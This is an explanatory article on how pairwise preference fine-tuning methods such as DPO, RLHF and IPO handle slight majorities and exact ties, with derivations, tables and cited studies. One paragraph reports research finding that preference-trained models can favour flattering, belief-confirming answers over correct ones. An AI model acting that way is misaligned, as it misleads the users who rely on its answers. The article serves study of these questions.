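# Does fine-tuning on pairwise comparisons recover the preferred answer when the preference is slight?

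## What is a preference margin, and what counts as recovering the preferred answer?

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on judgments about which of two answers is better. It comes late in training, after pre-training, where the model learns to predict large amounts of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers. A judge (a paid annotator, a user, or sometimes another language model) reads a prompt and two answers and picks one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and train the model to make the chosen answers more probable relative to the rejected ones.

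When nearly every judge picks the same answer, it is fairly clear what training should achieve. Many pairs are closer, though. When judges split 55 to 45, it is unclear whether training recovers the slightly preferred answer and what should count as recovering it.

Suppose a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Answer A recommends gold and answer B recommends silver, each in a few words. A hundred judges compare the two; 55 prefer A and 45 prefer B. Take those hundred to be the whole population of interest, not a sample from it. The preference share of A, written p, is then 0.55, and the signed preference margin, written m, is the log-odds of that share:

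m = ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

An even split gives m = 0, and swapping the answers' labels flips its sign. A 75% majority gives 1.10, a 99% majority gives 4.60, and a unanimous preference makes m infinite. A margin of 0.20 is therefore small.

"Preferred" here always means preferred by a particular source. Li (2026) states in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* that the ordering may come from a human population, an expert rule system or a stronger model, and that each choice defines a different target.

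### How judgments change the model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Researchers call the model a policy when they view it this way. Preference training starts from a fixed copy of the model, called the reference policy, and penalises the trained policy for moving away from it.

The older of the two main routes is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developers sample pairs of answers from the fine-tuned model, have people mark which answer they prefer, and fit a separate reward model that scores each answer. They then train the policy by reinforcement learning to maximise its expected score minus a penalty, which is β (beta) times its divergence from the reference policy. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Without the penalty,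 the policy could drift to answers that the reward model scores inaccurately, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

The reward model usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has one score r, and that

probability of preferring A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The log-odds of preferring A to B are therefore the difference of the two scores. In the necklace example, any two scores 0.20 apart fit. The assumption doesn't restrict a single pair, since some difference of scores fits any share strictly between 0 and 1, but it does restrict three answers. Suppose answer C recommends platinum, 55% of judges prefer A to B, and 55% prefer B to C. The score differences add to 0.40, so the assumption implies that about 60% prefer A to C. If only 55% do, no set of scores fits all three shares,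 even though the judges' ordering is consistent. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a larger model does not remove this kind of error, because the error comes from using one score per answer.

The other route, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), is the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed. It skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs. Write π for the trained policy and π_ref for the reference. The learned margin is

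d = β × [ ln(π(A) / π(B)) − ln(π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) ]

and the loss on a pair with A as the chosen answer is −ln σ(d). If the label names B, the loss is −ln σ(−d). At the start the policy equals the reference, so d = 0 and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Each training step on a pair labelled A raises the probability of A relative to B, with a weight of σ(−d), which is one half at the start and shrinks as d grows. A larger β means that a smaller shift in the policy produces the same d, which is how β holds the policy close to the reference.

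Over the whole population's labels, the expected loss is lowest where d equals m, which Wills and colleagues state as a standard property of the logistic loss. This result depends on having the labels of the 45 judges as well as those of the 55, and training data often lack the minority's labels. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, note that most datasets either use one judge per pair or release only the majority verdict. The necklace pair would then appear as a single line, with A chosen and B rejected, as it would if all hundred judges had wanted gold.

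### Four quantities that share the name "margin"

Papers on close pairs use "margin" in at least four senses, and a pair can be close in one sense and far apart in another. The population margin m depends on how many judges prefer A, not on how strong their preferences are.

A rating gap measures how strongly a judge prefers one answer, while m depends on the share of judges who prefer it. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset, judges rate each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) classifies a gap of one point as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one. If all hundred judges give gold a 4 and silver a 3, every preference is slight, yet p is 1 and m is infinite. If 55 judges give gold a 5 and silver a 2 while the other 45 do the reverse, every judge has a significant preference, but the average gap in gold's favor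 is only 0.3 points and m is 0.20.

A preference margin can also mean confidence, which a judge can state or a model can compute. Judges for HelpSteer3, a later dataset, mark the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested these marks by hiding one judge's verdict and predicting it from the others. The hidden judge agreed with the others 96.35% of the time when their average strength was low, and 100% of the time when it was middling or high. These figures cover only cases where the remaining judges all preferred the same answer. Khorasani and colleagues do not treat the marks as calibrated probabilities, so "slightly better" should not be read as a 55% probability.

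A computed confidence, by contrast, is meant as a probability. The training method in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses human labels for some pairs and, for the rest, a model's estimated probability q that the stored winner is preferred. The loss is −q ln σ(d) − (1 − q) ln σ(−d), which is lowest at d ≈ 0.20 when q = 0.55. Human-labelled pairs get q = 1, so a single person's choice is treated as certain.

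The learned margin d describes the model, not the judges. Chen and colleagues call it the "reward margin". *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) ranks tied pairs by the absolute size of a margin computed from the DPO policy and the reference policy. This makes sense only because d can be large even when the judges have no preference. Khorasani and colleagues use two margins in one formula. Before computing the loss, they subtract from the learned margin an amount that depends on how strong the judge said the preference was.

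### Four tests of recovery

The weakest test is whether d is positive, meaning that the ratio of A to B has risen relative to the reference. The reward accuracy is the share of pairs that pass this test. Wills and colleagues use a similar measure, "contextual preference accuracy", which counts individual judgments instead of majority verdicts. The best possible score for the necklace pair on this measure is 0.55, because 45 of the 100 judgments disagree with the majority regardless of the policy.

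A harder test is whether A is now more probable than B, and the share of pairs that pass this one is the ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues consider it the more important of the two in practice, since the answers people see come from the policy itself and not from its ratio to the reference. Li works with the same quantity on a log scale: zero means that A and B are equally probable, and ln 2 means that A is twice as probable. Rearranging the definition of d shows how the two tests relate:

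ln(π(A) / π(B)) = ln(π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) + d/β

If the reference policy favours B, a positive d may not be enough. The table gives invented probabilities for the necklace pair, with β = 0.1. The remaining probability goes to other answers.

| Policy | Probability of A | Probability of B | A's share of the two | d | Ratio rose? | A ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 40% | 20% | 0 | – | no |
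| Trained, case 1 | 15% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | yes | no |
| Trained, case 2 | 8% | 16% | 33% | 0.07 | yes | no |
| Trained, case 3 | 40% | 10% | 80% | 0.28 | yes | yes |
| Trained, case 4 | 33% | 27% | 55% | 0.16 | yes | yes |

In case 1, the ratio of A (gold) to B (silver) has doubled, which reward accuracy counts as a success, but the model still recommends silver twice as often as gold. Gold overtakes silver only once d exceeds 0.1 × ln 4, about 0.14. Case 2 has the same d as case 1, although gold has become less probable than before training. Wills and colleagues warn that both answers can lose probability while their ratio shifts toward the preferred one.

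A policy can pass the harder test and still fail the easier one. If the reference policy favoured gold four to one and fine-tuning reduced that to two to one, gold would still be ahead, but d would be negative. Length also complicates ranking accuracy. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments a model generates one at a time), so a long preferred answer can rank below a short rejected one merely because it is longer. Chen and colleagues therefore also report a length-normalised version, but they point out that it is unclear how to sample answers from normalised probabilities.

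A third test requires the policy's probabilities to match the split of opinion, not just its order, so gold and silver should be in the proportion 55 to 45. Case 4 passes and case 3 fails. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) calls this failure "majority-default collapse", where a model concentrates on one option although the surveyed population gives others substantial support. Opinion is often split enough for this to happen. In GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers by country, no option exceeds 60% in 56.8% of the question-country pairs.

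Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, built a coarser version of this test. They took survey questions on which two demographic groups have different majority answers, trained models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, and counted how often the trained model's answers matched each group's. If one group supplies 60% of the training answers and the model matches that group on more than 60% of the questions where it matches either, it has amplified the imbalance. Because the score averages over questions, a model could match the training split overall without matching it on any particular question.

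Whether a model should pass this third test depends on the subject. Rafailov and colleagues note that developers may want a model to know about a misconception that half the population believes, but certainly do not want the model to assert it in half of its replies. For necklaces, a 55:45 mix seems harmless, perhaps even desirable.

The last test uses answers the trained model generates, instead of the pair, and checks whether they are judged better. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the model's answer to a competitor's. This is the strongest test in that it measures what users receive, but its results can differ from those of the other tests. In case 2 of the table, the combined probability of the two necklace answers falls from 50% to 24%, so the user's experience depends mostly on the answers that replaced them. When Chen and colleagues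 trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, ranking accuracy and win rate (with GPT-4 as the judge) rose together early in training, but later ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

### What a slight preference can mean

A 55:45 split can arise in different ways. The judges may have no preference, but a trivial cue, such as which answer came first, sways a few of them. They may all lean towards gold but judge carelessly. Or 55% may firmly prefer gold and 45% silver. In each case, p and m are the same, and an ideal learner would learn the same thing from the labels.

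Khorasani and colleagues model careless judging as noise that varies from prompt to prompt. The probability of preferring A is then σ(gap / noise), so we can learn only the ratio from comparisons. A true gap of 0.2 with a noise level of 1 gives a probability of 55%, and so does a true gap of 2 with a noise level of 10.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) borrow finer distinctions from survey research. A label may come from a genuine preference, from one the judge made up on the spot, from a fault in the questionnaire, or from a judge who had no view but had to answer. They accept that a judge who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can defensibly train on, but they object to treating every inconsistent label that way. When they removed the most inconsistent judges, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful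 flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Those were ratings of harm, not choices between answers, so the figure does not carry over directly, but it suggests that a thin majority can depend on which judges are included.

Genuine disagreement also seems to be common. Zhang and colleagues found that judges disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, which has four judges per pair, and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They excluded pairs on which no judge had more than a slight preference, so indifference does not inflate these figures. They read samples of the disputed pairs and traced most of the disputes to matters like length, complexity and unclear prompts, and fewer to errors. Judges disagreed, for example, over a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a MultiPref prompt about gold and silver necklaces.

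Near-even totals can also hide clear majorities within groups. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, cite a Malaysian youth survey in which 49% favoured keeping ethnic-based privileges and 48% favoured equal treatment, a margin of about 0.02. Among Malay respondents, 73% favoured the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians favoured equal treatment. In their own small study, 20 Malaysians marked answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority. Acceptable is a lower bar than preferred, but naming one winner on such prompts still makes a good runner-up look like a bad answer.

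The preferred answer may be false. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people sometimes prefer a convincingly written answer that flatters their beliefs to a correct one, and that models trained to predict human preferences do the same. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which this bias in the labels makes the learned reward favour agreement over correctness. But *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, with many ties. The largest differences were often in places where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

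More judges would not necessarily reduce this kind of bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that judges who work under the same conditions can err in the same direction, in which case checking that they agree does not remove the error. With a margin of 0.20, a shared bias that changes the choices of just over five judges in a hundred is enough to change which answer counts as preferred.

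## What would perfect training do with a small margin or an exact tie?

Suppose the training data contain every judge's label for every pair, so that a 55:45 split appears as 55 labels one way and 45 the other. Suppose also that the policy can fit any set of scores and that training finds the exact minimum of its loss. No real training run meets these conditions, but DPO and RLHF are designed to approximate the policy that would result. Even that policy does not always give the slightly preferred answer the higher probability.

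### The ideal ratio of A to B

Take a single pair on which a share p of the judges prefers A. The expected DPO loss over all their labels is

L(d) = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d)

The slope of ln σ(d) is σ(−d), which equals 1 − σ(d). The slope of the loss is therefore

L′(d) = −p (1 − σ(d)) + (1 − p) σ(d) = σ(d) − p

It is zero where σ(d) = p, which means d = ln(p / (1 − p)) = m. Because σ(d) rises steadily with d, the loss falls until d reaches m and rises afterwards, so there is only one minimum. Putting d = m into the earlier formula for the trained policy's log-ratio gives the ideal one:

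ln(π(A) / π(B)) = ln(π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) + m/β

Chen and colleagues prove this in an equivalent form, in which perfect training multiplies the reference policy's ratio of A to B by (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

RLHF arrives at the same ratio by another route. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to its penalised objective:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the score of answer y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the full proof that π* is the best policy. For any policy π, dividing the objective by β and rearranging gives ln Z minus the divergence of π from π*. Since ln Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, the objective is highest at π*.

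Dividing π*(A) by π*(B) cancels Z and leaves the reference ratio times exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). Under the Bradley-Terry model, r(A) − r(B) equals m, which gives the same formula as DPO.

When no set of scores fits the shares for three or more answers, the difference between the best-fitting scores replaces m. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that DPO and RLHF still have the same ideal policy in that case, if a finite best fit exists.

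### How large a majority must be

Answer A ends up more probable than B when the trained log-ratio is positive:

m > β × ln(π_ref(B) / π_ref(A))

If the reference policy favours A or gives both answers equal probability, any majority for A is enough to make the trained policy favour A. If the reference favours B, the majority has to be large enough to overcome that lead. The table gives A's share of the pair's combined probability after perfect training with β = 0.1. The last column gives the reference's lead in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A lead of 20 nats is a ratio of e^20, or about 485 million to one.

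| Judges who prefer A | Reference even | Reference favours B ten to one | Reference favours B by 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 9% | under 0.01% |
| 51% | 60% | 13% | under 0.01% |
| 55% | 88% | 43% | under 0.01% |
| 60% | 98% | 85% | under 0.01% |
| 75% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.01% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 88% |

If 55% of people prefer A and the reference favors the other answer ten to one, the sum is −2.30 + 0.20/0.1, or about −0.30, which gives A 43% of the pair's probability. A gets more than half only when m exceeds 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 0.230, which corresponds to p ≈ 0.557.

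In the necklace example, the reference policy favoured silver four to one, which puts the crossover at about 53.5%. The judges' 55% preference for gold is above that, so perfect training would make gold the more probable recommendation. It would give gold about 65% of the pair's probability, which is more than the judges' 55%.

Long answers can easily produce a lead of 20 nats. If A has 40 more tokens than B, and the reference gives each extra token a probability of about 61%, each one lowers A's log-probability by about half a nat, for a total of 20. To put A ahead at β = 0.1, m must exceed 2, which means more than 88% of judges must prefer A. A slight preference can't put A ahead, even with unlimited data. Between one-line answers with similar wording, the reference ratio is often modest, and a majority of a few points can decide the order.

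Chen and colleagues applied the condition to the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a collection of comparisons that includes how the raters split. They calculated the ranking accuracy that four publicly available models would reach if training were perfect. The result depends on β, so they tried a range of values. The median ideal accuracy was 93% for Gemma 7B IT and 99% for each of the other three models, and the lowest was 67%, also for Gemma. In theory, then, perfect training could overcome the reference's preferences on most of these pairs. But the calculation treats the raters' observed split as the true one, and a unanimous pair would get an infinite shift, so Chen and colleagues replaced a share of 1 with one slightly below it. We can infer little about the 51% and 55% cases from an average that includes such pairs.

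### How β turns a slight majority into a large one

The ideal formula raises the judges' odds to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1 that is the tenth power, so odds of 55 to 45, or 1.22 to one, become 7.4 to one, which gives the 88% in the table. At β = 1, the odds stay the same.

| β | A's share after a 51% majority, even reference | A's share after a 55% majority, even reference | Majority needed if the reference favours B ten to one |
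|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98% | over 99.9% | 50.6% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 88% | 55.7% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 60% | 76.0% |
| 1 | 51% | 55% | 90.9% |

Choosing β alone cannot ensure both that the slight favourite comes out on top and that the probabilities reflect the split of opinion. At β = 1, training from a reference model that gives both answers equal probability produces exactly a 55:45 split, but a 55% majority can overturn only a reference lead of up to 1.22 to one. At β = 0.01, the same majority can overturn a lead of about 520 million to one, but the answer favoured by the other 45% practically disappears.

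*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that if the penalty falls to zero, the policy gives the majority answer every time, even when the preference is only 51 to 49. But keeping the penalty passes on the reference model's own bias.

When β is very small, small changes in p near 50% also change the outcome sharply. With β = 0.001 and an even reference, A's probability after training is 98% if a 50.1% majority prefers A, 50% if there is an exact tie, and 2% if a 50.1% majority prefers B.

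### An exact tie keeps the reference's ratio

At p = 0.5, m is zero and the formula loses its second term:

π(A) / π(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)

Perfect training on an exact tie doesn't change the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. If silver was four times as probable as the other answer under the reference model, it still is after training on a 50:50 split. Which answer is more probable after training therefore depends only on the reference model, not on the judges. This holds for any β, because the log-odds of a 50:50 split are zero, and zero divided by β is still zero.

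Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, draw the same conclusion from the ideal formula. They describe tied pairs as a form of regularisation, because each one gives the policy a reason to stay close to the reference. (They also propose losses with a separate outcome for ties, which are a different matter from the standard loss discussed here.)

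Training can change the probabilities of two tied answers while keeping their ratio the same. Suppose the reference gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Judges are evenly split between A and B, but prefer each of them to C by three to one. Scores of ln 3 for A and B and 0 for C fit these preferences exactly. With β = 1, the ideal policy multiplies the reference probabilities of A and B by 3 and that of C by 1, giving 1.2, 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing each by their total, 2.2, gives the probabilities in the third column. The last column gives the probabilities if judges instead prefer C to each of the others by three to one.

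| Answer | Reference | Judges prefer A and B to C | Judges prefer C to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40.0% | 54.5% | 22.2% |
| B | 20.0% | 27.3% | 11.1% |
| C | 40.0% | 18.2% | 66.7% |

A is twice as probable as B in every column. These two tied answers both become more probable when they beat C and less probable when C beats them, so a change in one's probability doesn't show how judges compared it with the other.

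If nobody compares C with A or B, the DPO loss does not determine C's probability. The loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40% for A, B and C give the same loss as 2%, 1% and 97%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues make this point for their own loss, with an example in which infinitely many policies minimize it. The RLHF objective is stricter because its penalty covers every answer. Once the reward model has scored C, even by extrapolating from other prompts, only one policy is ideal.

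The tie result can fail when the judges' preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose judges split evenly between A and B, but 75% prefer A to C and only 60% prefer B to C. No scores fit all three shares, because a tie between A and B requires equal scores, which would give A and B equal results against C. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores put A about 0.21 above B because A does better against C. At β = 0.1, this gap multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by about eight, even though judges split evenly between them. This cannot happen when a prompt has only two answers in the data.

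### Opposite labels cancel, but a single label does not

The same results appear in the individual training steps, which makes it easier to see why they depend on having the minority's labels. A label for A pushes the log-ratio of A to B upwards with the weight σ(−d) given earlier, and a label for B pushes it downwards with weight σ(d). The gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive multiplies both by β, so if n_A labels favour A and n_B favour B, the net upward push is

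β × [ n_A σ(−d) − n_B σ(d) ]

At the start, with 50 labels each way, the upward and downward pushes are both 25β, so the pair has no effect on the policy. If training on other pairs moves d to 1, the weights become 0.27 for the labels that favour A and 0.73 for those that favour B. The net push is about 23β downwards, back towards zero. A pair with balanced labels therefore holds the ratio at the reference's value.

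With 55 labels for A and 45 for B, the net push at the start is 27.5β − 22.5β = 5β. If all hundred judges preferred A, it would be 50β, ten times as much. The push shrinks as d grows and reaches zero when 55σ(−d) = 45σ(d), which is again d = m ≈ 0.20. The minimum is also very shallow. The expected loss per label falls only from 0.693 at the start to 0.688 at the ideal margin. Perfect training achieves this reduction by assumption, but it is small compared with the reduction available from clear pairs.

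Now suppose the dataset keeps only one label for a tied pair, chosen by a coin flip, and it names A. The push weakens as d grows, but it never reaches zero and nothing opposes it, so the loss keeps falling and the pair has no finite ideal ratio. In the formula, an observed share of 1 makes m infinite, and dividing m by β leaves it infinite however large β is.

Chen and colleagues therefore warn against confusing a unanimous population with a single reported judgment. Under this objective, an infinite ratio is the correct target when the population is unanimous, but a single judgment requires a better estimate of p. The loss doesn't distinguish the two cases. Storing only the majority verdict creates the same problem, so the ideal ratio for the necklace pair becomes infinite instead of 7.4 times the reference's.

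Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a toy setting with three answers and no language model. Each pair had one label, and all the labels were consistent with a single ranking of the answers. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on the top answer at every strength of regularisation they tried. They suggest that RLHF may be less vulnerable in practice. The ideal reward scores for such labels are also infinite, but developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite, so the policy trained on them stays closer to the reference. On this view, DPO loses the protection of an imperfectly fitted reward model because it doesn't train one.

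Another of their toy examples appears to contradict the tie result, but its dataset is probably misprinted. The printed dataset has one label for A over B, one for B over A, and no comparisons involving a third answer, and they report that DPO ignored the reference completely. With those labels, however, the two preferences cancel at the reference ratio, where the loss is already at its minimum. The surrounding discussion also concerns an answer that never wins a comparison, whereas A and B each win one in the printed data.

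When a dataset contains many different tied pairs, each with one arbitrary label, a fully flexible policy could fit every label separately and push each pair far from the reference. A less flexible policy has to treat similar pairs alike, so the arbitrary labels partly cancel across pairs. Chen, Yang and colleagues provide some evidence from machine translation. They generated 32 translations of each sentence, scored them with an automatic quality measure, and used the two with the closest scores as a tied pair, labelling the higher-scoring one as the winner. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on these pairs together with clear ones. At β = 0.1, the average learned margin was 0.4 on new tied pairs and 2.4 on new clear pairs.

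That average is close to the ideal value of zero, but the standard deviation on the tied pairs was 4.8, and a margin of 4.8 corresponds to a 99% preference. Many ties must have ended up with a strong learned preference in one direction or the other, and the average is small because these preferences roughly cancel out.

### IPO near a tie

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) to limit these shifts. DPO and RLHF in effect reward the log-odds of being preferred, which have no upper limit. Raising p from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the log-odds, as does raising it from 99% to about 99.2%. IPO rewards the preference share itself, which cannot exceed 1, and subtracts τ (tau) times the divergence from the reference, where τ plays the same role as β in DPO.

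The ideal IPO policy shifts the log-ratio of A to B by

[ P(A) − P(B) ] / τ

where P(A) is the probability that a judge prefers A to an answer drawn at random from the pool of answers under comparison. Suppose the pool contains only A and B, with A making up a fraction a of it. An answer drawn against a copy of itself wins half the time, so

P(A) = a/2 + (1 − a)p

P(B) = a(1 − p) + (1 − a)/2

The difference is p − 1/2, whatever a is. The ideal log-ratio is therefore

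ln(π(A) / π(B)) = ln(π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) + (p − 1/2)/τ

This agrees with the case that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues work out, in which everyone prefers A and the reference gives both answers equal probability: P(A) is 3/4, P(B) is 1/4, and the trained policy gives A a probability of σ(0.5/τ). Their training loss gives the same result. For each label, the loss is the squared difference between the shift towards the chosen answer and a fixed target of 1/(2τ). Measured as a shift towards A, the target is +1/(2τ) for the share p of labels that choose A and −1/(2τ) for the rest. The squared error is lowest at the average target, (2p − 1)/(2τ), or (p − 1/2)/τ.

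When two answers tie exactly, their ratio therefore stays at the reference's, as it does under DPO. Near a tie, the two methods give nearly the same shift if τ = β/4. The log-odds curve has a slope of 4 at p = 1/2, so m ≈ 4(p − 1/2) there, and DPO's shift of m/β is approximately (p − 1/2)/(β/4).

The losses themselves match for the same reason. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat DPO and IPO as members of one family of convex losses, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) sets out the expansion they use around a learned margin of zero. One term, proportional to the margin, favours the chosen answer, and a second, proportional to its square, holds the policy near the reference. For DPO, averaging over both kinds of label gives

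L(d) ≈ ln 2 − (p − 1/2)d + d²/8

which is lowest at d = 4(p − 1/2). IPO's squared loss has no further terms, so for IPO the corresponding expansion is exact. DPO's further terms matter only when d is large.

The table compares the ideal shifts, in nats, at β = 0.1 and the matching τ = 0.025.

| Judges who prefer A | DPO shift | IPO shift |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 51% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 55% | 2.01 | 2.00 |
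| 60% | 4.05 | 4.00 |
| 75% | 10.99 | 10.00 |
| 90% | 21.97 | 16.00 |
| 99% | 45.95 | 19.60 |
| 100% | infinite | 20.00 |

For slight preferences, choosing IPO over DPO makes almost no difference to the ideal outcome. If the reference favours B ten to one, both methods need a little under 56% of judges to prefer A before they rank it first. The methods differ more for strong preferences, at the other end of the table, because IPO's shift can never exceed 1/(2τ). Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference favours the wrong answer by more than this amount, a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks the pair wrongly. In the long-answer example, where the reference favours B by 20 nats, DPO puts A ahead once 88% of judges prefer it, while IPO with τ = 0.025 needs all of them to prefer A just to make the two answers equally likely.

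The match also depends on having labels in the true proportions. If the dataset keeps one label per pair, IPO's target is a shift of 1/(2τ) for every pair, whether the judges were unanimous or evenly split. At τ = 0.025, a random label on a tied pair would change the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by a factor of 485 million. This is finite, unlike DPO's target, but far too large for a tie. A larger τ reduces the error. At τ = 1, with a reference model that rates the two answers equally likely, the labeled winner of a tied pair gets 62% of the pair's probability. But a unanimous preference also gets 62%, and a 55% majority with all its labels kept gets only 51%.

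## How can the sign and size of a margin be measured?

All the ideal outcomes above depend on m, which no dataset records. Researchers have to estimate it from votes, ratings or another model's verdicts. Almost any method finds the right sign on a clear pair, but the error can easily exceed the margin on the necklace pair, where m is only 0.20.

### Counting votes

The most direct method is to ask n people to compare the same two answers. If k of them pick A, the estimates are

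estimated p = k / n

estimated m = ln(k / (n − k))

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, note that the estimated share is right on average and that its variance is proportional to 1/n. With few votes, the log-odds can take only a few values. Three judges can produce only minus infinity, −0.69, 0.69 or infinity. Ten judges can produce 0 or 0.41 but nothing in between, so they cannot give the true value for the necklace pair. Statisticians often add half a vote to each side to avoid the infinities, which turns three unanimous votes into ln(3.5/0.5), or about 1.95.

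The labeling work grows with n, the number of votes per pair, and most preference datasets have few votes per pair. Li and colleagues wanted ten but found too few datasets with that many human raters, so they used an AI model to cast the votes.

Votes also confuse a divided population with an indifferent one. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove that if judges must choose A or B, no number of votes reveals how many had no preference. These three invented populations produce the same result:

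| Prefer gold | Prefer silver | No preference | How the indifferent judges vote | Votes for gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 0% | – | 55% |
| 11% | 9% | 80% | 55% for gold | 55% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 56% for gold, because it always comes first | 55% |

A "no preference" button would show that most judges in the last two populations are indifferent. Showing gold first to half the judges and silver first to the other half would bring the vote in the last population back to 50%.

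### Graded labels and rating gaps

A graded label records how much better a judge finds one answer, as well as which one. The judge chooses between "much better", "slightly better" and "the same", and the analyst converts the choice to a score v from +2 (A much better) to −2 (B much better) and averages over judges. Giving a graded label takes barely longer than voting. But the average depends on both how large the difference is and how freely each judge uses strong words. If two judges find A slightly better and one finds B much better, the average is zero, although two in three prefer A.

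Turning v into a probability requires a convention. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) uses σ(v), which gives an answer rated "slightly better" a 73% chance of winning and one rated "much better" an 88% chance. As with the HelpSteer3 strength marks described earlier, people's actual choices may not match these numbers.

Rating gaps come from scoring each answer separately:

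gap = s(A) − s(B)

Measuring the margin from ratings takes the least work when a dataset already has them, and four answers need only four ratings instead of six pairwise comparisons. But raters use scales differently. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, point out that two people can agree on which answer is better and still score the pair inconsistently. AI raters can also be affected by the order of the score descriptions in their instructions. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six AI raters on four datasets and found that reordering the descriptions changed which answer came top on 15% to 41% of prompts.

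Chittepu and colleagues propose asking which of two preferences is stronger. Someone who says that gold over silver is a stronger preference than tea over coffee has stated that

r(gold) − r(silver) > r(tea) − r(coffee)

Answers like this rank margins by size without anyone having to name a number. Each comparison of preferences requires an extra judgment, though each preference needs only a few comparisons. Asking the question assumes that gold beats silver and tea beats coffee, which is uncertain when a pair is close. The main experiment took its answers from existing AI ratings, so it can't show that people find the question easier than a rating scale.

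### How common are close pairs?

Small margins are very common when measured by the gap between two answers' ratings. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, looked at UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset of about 61,000 pairs of answers rated by language models. The two ratings differ by less than one point in roughly half of the pairs, and by less than half a point in 7,387 of them, about 12%. In a smaller dataset of 7,000 pairs from the company Argilla, the gap is also below one point in about half. Exact ties are frequent too. Gondara and colleagues sampled 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and 28% had two or more answers sharing the top score.

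These figures depend heavily on the rating scale. Gondara and colleagues had three AI judges score the same 15,406 UltraFeedback answers in several formats. Each range below spans the three judges. The last column gives the number of levels that would produce the same tie rate if a judge used all of them equally often.

| Format | Two random answers get the same score | Prompts with a tie for the top score | Effective levels |
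|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50–58% | 77–78% | 1.7–2.0 |
| 1 to 5 | 24–30% | 60–66% | 3.3–4.2 |
| 0 to 100 | 10–14% | 40–47% | 7.0–9.9 |

The 0-to-100 scale has twenty times as many levels as the 1-to-5 scale but only two to three times the resolution, because between 75% and nearly 100% of the judges' scores were multiples of five. Judges can therefore give two answers the same score on a coarse scale even when a finer scale would show a preference.

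The claim that about half of UltraFeedback is close therefore describes the ratings of particular models on a particular scale. It does not mean that people would split evenly on half the pairs. There is also no formula for converting a one-point gap into a preference share. To find that share, someone would have to collect human votes on a sample of the rated pairs and see how often people choose the higher-rated answer at each gap.

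### Score differences from a model

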